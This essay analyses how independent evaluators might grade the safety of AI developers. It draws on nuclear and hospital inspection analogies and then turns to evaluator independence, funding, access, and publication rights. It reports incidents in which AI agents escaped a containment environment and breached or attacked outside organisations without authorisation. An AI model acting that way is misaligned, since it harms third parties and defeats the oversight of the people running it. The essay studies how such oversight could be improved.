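An NRC team found that signs of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the owner had missed several opportunities to identify it, Nuclear Engineering International reported. During the refuelling shutdown in 2000, someone showed the NRC's resident inspector an image of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid (image reproduced in GAO 2004). The plant had a programme for controlling this kind of corrosion that required cleaning and inspection, but the NRC said it "was not effectively implemented".

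The NRC later concluded that the damage was preventable. In *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, its task force blamed the agency, the owner and the industry for not following up on the lessons of earlier incidents. It also found that the owner had not given safety issues proper attention and that the NRC had not used everything it knew when it assessed the plant. The owner's investigators were harsher, and their slides, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, describe managers who focused on production and did the minimum that regulations required.

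The case does not prove that the 1997 grades were wrong when the NRC gave them, because they described the plant before the earliest known signs of corrosion. The plant might have deserved the grades and then declined, in which case they were out of date and evaluators should have revised them when rust appeared. But a plant with superior maintenance in 1997 would have had to decline quickly to miss such signs from 1998 on, so the NRC may instead have been too generous from the start.

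Davis-Besse shows that a plant with a good grade can still be seriously neglected, but it does not show that plants with good grades were no safer on average. People remember the case because it went wrong, and finding out how often a "superior" grade is mistaken would require looking at every plant that received one. Nuclear Engineering International reported much better results when other plants answered the NRC's questions about this kind of corrosion.

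Afterwards the NRC trained its inspectors to detect corrosion and leaks, made information about past problems easier to find, and changed its safety culture reviews to notice sooner when a plant stopped putting safety first. The training would help most in preventing the same failure again. The change to culture reviews could help with failures nobody has imagined yet, but it depends much more on inspectors' judgement.

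### Four ways to earn a grade a site doesn't deserve

A site can do better than usual while the evaluators are there. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a surprise inspection with those admitted in the surrounding weeks. A slightly smaller share of the patients admitted during the inspection died within 30 days. Staff can't fake a patient's survival, so they seem to have given better care, but only for that week.

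A programme can also exist on paper without being properly carried out, as the corrosion programme did at Davis-Besse. A manager who reads that such a programme exists may sincerely tell the evaluators that the company has dealt with the risk.

Evaluators' sympathy for their peers is harder to measure. Ugandan district inspectors passed pharmacies that should have failed, perhaps because they knew how little money the health centres had. A peer may also share a site's assumptions without sympathising with it. The NRC's task force knew of only two earlier cases of such corrosion, both in 1987. A visiting engineer who had cleaned up harmless boric acid deposits at his own plant for years might well have thought, therefore, that those at Davis-Besse were harmless too. Evaluators from outside the industry are less likely to share such assumptions, but they may not recognise boric acid.

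Rare disasters make all these errors hard to discover. Suppose that five developers with good grades each have a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe in any year, and that five with poor grades each have a 2 percent chance. The grades then correspond to a tenfold difference in risk, far more than anyone has shown for hospitals. Yet the chance that none of the ten has a catastrophe in the next ten years is

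0.998⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33

In a third of such decades, no one could tell from the outcomes which grades were right. Even if a grading scheme were worthless, its defenders could cite ten years without a catastrophe as proof that it worked.

Evaluators can learn more about whether grades track safety by predicting events smaller than disasters. When they give a developer a 4 for monitoring, they could also predict that its staff will open at least 95 percent of planted alerts within an hour. A separate team could then plant alerts at unannounced times over the next six months and count how many the staff open in time. If developers with a 4 did no better than those with a 2, something would be wrong with the grades. Good results would be less conclusive, since a real attack may look nothing like a planted one. Still, evaluators could run this test every year, whereas they might wait decades for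 enough disasters to check the grades against.

### The July 2026 index and the July 2026 incidents

In early July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published its AI Safety Index, which ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. By the end of the month, both companies had disclosed that their models had acted against outside organisations without authorisation. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These facts alone might suggest that the institute had ranked the companies in reverse order.

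The number of incidents a company has depends on how much it runs its agents as well as on how safe they are. If OpenAI ran agents for 100 times as many hours as Mistral and was ten times as safe per hour, it would still have ten times as many incidents. If incidents struck two of the nine companies at random, the chance that they would hit exactly the top two would be 1 in 36, or about 3 percent. By the usual statistical convention, that would count as evidence that better grades go with more incidents, but the calculation does not adjust for how much each company runs its agents.

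Companies that monitor their agents closely tend to report more incidents, and both close monitoring and openness would raise a company's grades in the index. The result also depends on which month is chosen. The Future of Life Institute mentions an earlier incident at Alibaba Cloud in which agents acted without permission. Alibaba ranked sixth, so including that incident makes the pattern much less striking.

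The comparison shows that a company can rank first or second and still have a serious failure of control. The institute never claimed that a high rank ruled this out. It gave Anthropic only a C+, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use. Some of Anthropic's breaches may have happened before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the company had not disclosed them by then.

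The incidents are more useful for checking whether the index covers the right things. Anthropic's breaches happened during tests, and OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. OpenAI had the best record in the index's risk assessment domain, but none of the indicators in that domain covers whether the tests themselves are secure.

One of the other indicators does cover how companies monitor and control models they use internally. It is one of four in the existential safety domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If graders weighted the four equally, the indicator would count for 1/24 of the total, and going from an F to an A on it would raise a company's overall score by only about 0.17 points. The institute's questionnaire had three questions about internal use and 16 about whistleblowing.

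The institute's written comments were more informative about where OpenAI was vulnerable than the C it gave the company. The institute warned that the industry had paid too little attention to the risks of using models internally, and recommended that OpenAI evaluate those risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said that outsiders had finished their tests only after a period of such use. However, the institute did not predict an attack on another company, and it criticised other developers on the same subject.

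Testing the grades themselves would take many more cases. Suppose developers with poor grades have incidents at twice the rate of those with good grades, and both groups run the same number of agents and search equally hard for incidents. Researchers would need roughly 70 incidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would also need each company's number of agent hours and some measure of how thoroughly it searches its logs. Companies hold most of that information, and evaluators could ask for it on a site visit.

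## Who pays, who sees what, and who decides what is published

Competent evaluators with a sound method can still produce a misleading grade if the developer chose them, paid them, limited what they saw or edited what they wrote. This can happen without any pressure from the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors need a company's cooperation to see its next model, which gives them a reason to avoid findings that might end the relationship.

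### How a developer can influence its own grade

Selection matters because honest evaluators differ. Suppose that a developer deserves a 2 for monitoring, and that each of five qualified firms has an independent 20 percent chance of giving it a 3. If somebody else picks the firm, the chance of a 3 is 20 percent. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the most generous, the chance is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

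The firm a developer hires may sincerely believe the developer deserves the 3. The obvious safeguard is for a third party to choose the firm. It should also choose the individual evaluators, since a developer could otherwise pick the most lenient people within a strict firm. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the teams that assess it.

Payment is harder to deal with. Nearly everyone agrees that an evaluator's fee shouldn't depend on the findings, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when firms competing for clients drifted into "rubber stamping". Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. An evaluator whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal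 fees would get 20 percent of its income from each, and would have to earn more than half its income elsewhere to bring each one's share below 10 percent.

With pooled funding, the evaluator's income would not depend on any one developer's goodwill. The money could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or insurers. Insurers want accurate grades because they pay for losses. However, a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy covers, and insurers have no financial reason to care about the excess. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which arrangement works best and recommended none. A compulsory levy seems safer than donations, because a developer that dislikes its grade can stop donating.

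Evaluators can have conflicts of interest before anyone pays them. Many of the people who know enough to evaluate AI developers own shares in one, and former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. If that would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could still do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

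A developer can also influence a grade by refusing access. If it withholds the messages in which managers discussed a warning, evaluators may never learn that the warning existed. Access rights in a contract or a law help because a refusal is then a breach. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle disputes quickly. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors may do.

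Developers that can veto publication can suppress the worst reports. Suppose that evaluators visit ten developers and find five good and five poor. If four of the poor ones block their reports, readers see six reports, five of them good, and may conclude that most developers are good. Evaluators therefore need the right to publish without the developer's approval. They should also announce each visit before it starts, so that readers can count the missing reports.

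If a developer won't agree to all this, the evaluators can at least disclose the limits on their work. This is the easiest safeguard to adopt but also the weakest, because a reader who learns that the evaluators could not interview the monitoring staff knows to trust a grade of 3 less, but not whether it should have been a 2 or a 4.

### What readers must take on trust at each assurance level

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels rank audits by how little the auditors have to rely on the company's word, so readers can judge how much an audit could have missed. The costs in the table are loose estimates.

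| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, its reasoning, an organisation chart, written statements and interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Safety documents, records of decisions, past incidents, some logs and training data, staff from several departments | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
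| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring equipment works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks |

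The main weakness of AAL-1 is that it covers only one system. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, while a more capable model that only staff use has wider permissions and weaker monitoring. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". An AAL-2 auditor looks at more of the company and repeats some of its internal tests, so she can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but she would probably still miss a training run that the company had hidden.

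To see how much the level matters, suppose that one developer in ten conceals a serious problem. If an AAL-1 audit can't detect concealment, a clean report leaves the chance of a hidden problem at 10 percent. If an AAL-3 audit detects it 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

A graded evaluation should state its assurance level next to the grade, because a 3 from a team that took the company's word for most things is weaker evidence of safety than a 3 from a team that could open any file.

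Independence requirements also get stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 auditors only have to disclose the usual conflicts of interest, while AAL-2 auditors need accreditation, waiting periods and a reasonably diverse income. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. An oversight body also receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 requires several independently selected teams and probably government involvement.

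Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if substantial investment began soon. The arrangement METR has had at Anthropic since October seems closest to AAL-2. METR's six evaluators have months of access and can talk to staff, but Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models, which an AAL-3 auditor would expect to see.

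### Anthropic hires a business partner

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate it from the inside. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to expose flaws, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic argued that Accenture's experience of how businesses and governments use AI would inform its approach to safety.

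Anthropic pays for the work directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company's reason, the "importance and urgency of this work", and its view that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The reason is plausible for the first year, because rival companies would need time to agree on a fund, but it will become less convincing the longer the arrangement lasts. Money is evidently available, since Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years. That is an average of at least $200 million a year, enough in principle to pay for 200 audits at the lowest estimated cost of AAL-2.

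The two companies were already doing a lot of business together. In December 2025 they agreed that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). They also set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic lists Accenture as a consulting firm in its Claude Partner Network. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, another part of Accenture might find it harder to sell services built on Claude.

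On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of evaluation organisations whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer and control their own reports.
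2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings, methods and terms of access, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter.
4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

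Under the first condition, an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition, though it might well pass a limit on the share of its revenue that comes from the developer, since Anthropic probably provides only a small part of such a large consulting firm's income. A revenue limit guards against evaluators that couldn't survive losing the client. It doesn't address the risk covered by the ban on other business, which is that an evaluator's colleagues may have other services to sell to the developer.

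Several of the letter's supporters also have an interest in the outcome, because they run organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work. Strict rules on commercial ties would favour specialised nonprofits over consulting firms. The condition may still be reasonable, since financial auditors commonly face limits on selling consultancy to the companies they audit. But if developers could hire only small nonprofits, there might be too few evaluators to meet demand.

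Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its similar deal with Anthropic in December 2025. The evaluation agreement isn't exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to evaluate other developers in a similar way, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If Accenture sells several developers' products, it has less reason to favour any one of them, but more reason to reassure customers that AI in general is safe to buy.

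METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and planned to use its own money for its work at Anthropic. AFP reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator can refuse a developer's money much more easily than it can recruit experts with no personal ties to the developer, because the field is so small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time at specialised nonprofits and government institutes on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI.

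According to Clubic, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank's examiners come from its regulator, whereas Anthropic chose Accenture, pays it and can decline to renew the arrangement.

### The negotiations over who edits the report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

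The companies worried that evaluators would carry their secrets to competitors. The parties discussed limits on working for two developers at once, and also having a developer's own employees observe the evaluators. Observers would protect trade secrets but would also discourage staff from speaking openly.

Anthropic replied that the report that it sought significant control did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other, which partly confirms what the sources said.

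OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters saw one existing contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent. If a developer can classify the evidence for a poor grade as confidential, it can remove the reasons from the report and leave the grade.

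Reuters based its account of the talks on unnamed people, who may have hoped to strengthen the evaluators' position by speaking to the press. But Anthropic's later terms fit the account fairly well. On 15 October the company announced that it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. According to CNA, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

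Anthropic's other evaluators got less. SecureBio has the lowest of the three levels of access and still needs approval to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. It makes some sense to trust a new partner gradually, particularly with information about biological weapons. But Anthropic will make this decision just after reading what SecureBio wrote about it, which gives SecureBio an incentive to write favorably. Anthropic could remove this incentive by setting a date for the wider rights in advance, or by letting somebody else decide.

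Evaluators can feel such incentives even without a formal veto. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that some of their drafting, editing and redaction choices took account of the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

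Such candour is unusual and makes the report more credible, but it also shows that publication rights don't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with the developer. METR and Redwood could have written a harsher report, but they might have lost the next invitation. Their restraint was perhaps good for safety if it preserved their access. A grade would make the problem worse. An evaluator can adjust the tone of a paragraph in many small ways, but every reader will notice the difference between a 2 and a 1, and the developer will fight hardest over it.

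Developers' bargaining power also explains why evaluators accept terms they consider inadequate. Transluce's chief executive signed the open letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce agreed to work at OpenAI with only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. If Transluce had refused, OpenAI could have invited a less demanding evaluator.

### What agreements and laws require

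An evaluator with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about being invited back, but no agreement so far grants that right. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026, includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but Reuters notes that the accord doesn't specify how they should conduct their reviews. A company could therefore keep its promise with either a three-week test of one model or a year-long visit to the whole organisation.

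The EU's code of practice is more specific. It requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations of their most capable models, including after release, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. The exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more.

The code uses many qualitative standards, such as "appropriate measures" for a healthy risk culture. But it requires outside evaluation only of the models, so a developer can meet that requirement without letting anyone outside the company assess its risk culture. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of any leading developer's safety culture.

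Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law should go further. His outline, published on 30 November, has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on using AI to improve AI, and a link between progress in capabilities and in safety. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

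| | Status | Judgement against qualitative standards | Site visit | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Left open | Left open | None |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Yes, in many measures | Not required for external evaluation | None |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Probably, to decide whether safeguards have kept pace | Yes, through embedded evaluators | None reported |

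Amodei's outline comes closest to requiring a site visit by law. He argues that voluntary promises aren't enough, because one company that abandons them can endanger the public. Anthropic would benefit from a law that bound its competitors to things it already does, but that isn't a good reason to oppose the law if those things are worth doing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a more basic objection from critics who think slowing development won't prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, for instance, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

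If an unfavourable evaluation of a developer's safeguards could block a model worth billions of dollars, the developer would also have much more reason to influence, hire or sue the evaluators. A law that gives evaluations this power therefore needs to settle who picks and pays the evaluators as well.

### Who should run the scheme

The industry could run the evaluations itself, as American nuclear operators do. AI developers employ most of the people who understand how such companies work, and borrowing a few from each would give the evaluation teams expertise that outsiders take months to acquire. Companies may also accept criticism more readily from peers than from strangers.

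But the companies being graded would govern the organisation that grades them. The open letter's first condition rules this out, and the nuclear industry's own institute would not meet it. Without a regulator like the one that backs the nuclear institute, an industry body for AI could give every company a 3 for years, and no outsider would be in a position to object.

A government could assign evaluators, pay them from taxes and compel developers to let them in. Some governments have already hired people who can do this kind of technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field. Its American counterpart had far less, so there is good reason to doubt that the United States has enough people to evaluate its own developers this way for now, though a larger budget could fix that.

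Political interference would be harder to fix. A government that sees AI as a race with a foreign rival may not want its inspectors to report that the country's leading developer is unsafe. InfoCom notes that Trump has played down concerns about AI and warned that strict rules could slow American progress. Evaluators who answer to a president with those views might grade leniently, and a later president could use the evaluators to punish a company he disliked. Fixed terms of office and a duty to publish would make both kinds of interference more difficult, but governments now publish little about the evaluations they carry out.

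Third, private evaluators could do the work under a body that accredits them. Brundage and colleagues favour a version of this modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to set standards for financial auditors, inspect their work and punish bad practice. Private firms could grow faster than a government agency and pay enough to attract scarce experts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, and accreditation could bring in new ones.

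Accreditation alone doesn't stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. It establishes that a firm is competent, but a developer can still hire whichever competent firm it expects to be most lenient. Other firms will notice who wins the contracts, which gives them a reason to be lenient too. An accrediting body could correct this bias by inspecting the evidence behind grades that seem too generous, but competition for contracts would keep recreating it.

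The best arrangement probably combines private evaluators with a public body. The evaluators would visit developers and grade them, and the public body would accredit the evaluators, assign them to developers and pay them from a compulsory levy. The developer could ask for redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and the evaluators could publish everything else. Because the public body would not award grades itself, a politician who wanted a better grade for a favoured company would have to pressure several firms instead of one agency.

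Developers could try part of this without waiting for a law. Anthropic already says it prefers pooled funding. It could invite other developers to pay into a fund whose trustees choose the evaluators, and start with a single area such as monitoring. A member could still leave a voluntary fund after a bad grade, so each company should commit its money for several years before it learns who will evaluate it.

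Developers could fairly object to some assigned evaluators. A firm might be working closely with a direct competitor, or have no experience with the kind of model involved. The body could let each developer reject one firm from the list without giving a reason. Suppose one of five accredited firms would give a developer a 3 and the other four would give it a 2. A developer that chose its own evaluator could be sure of the 3 if it knew which firm to ask. If the body drew a firm at random, the developer's chance of a 3 would be 20 percent, or 25 percent if it first rejected one of the stricter firms.
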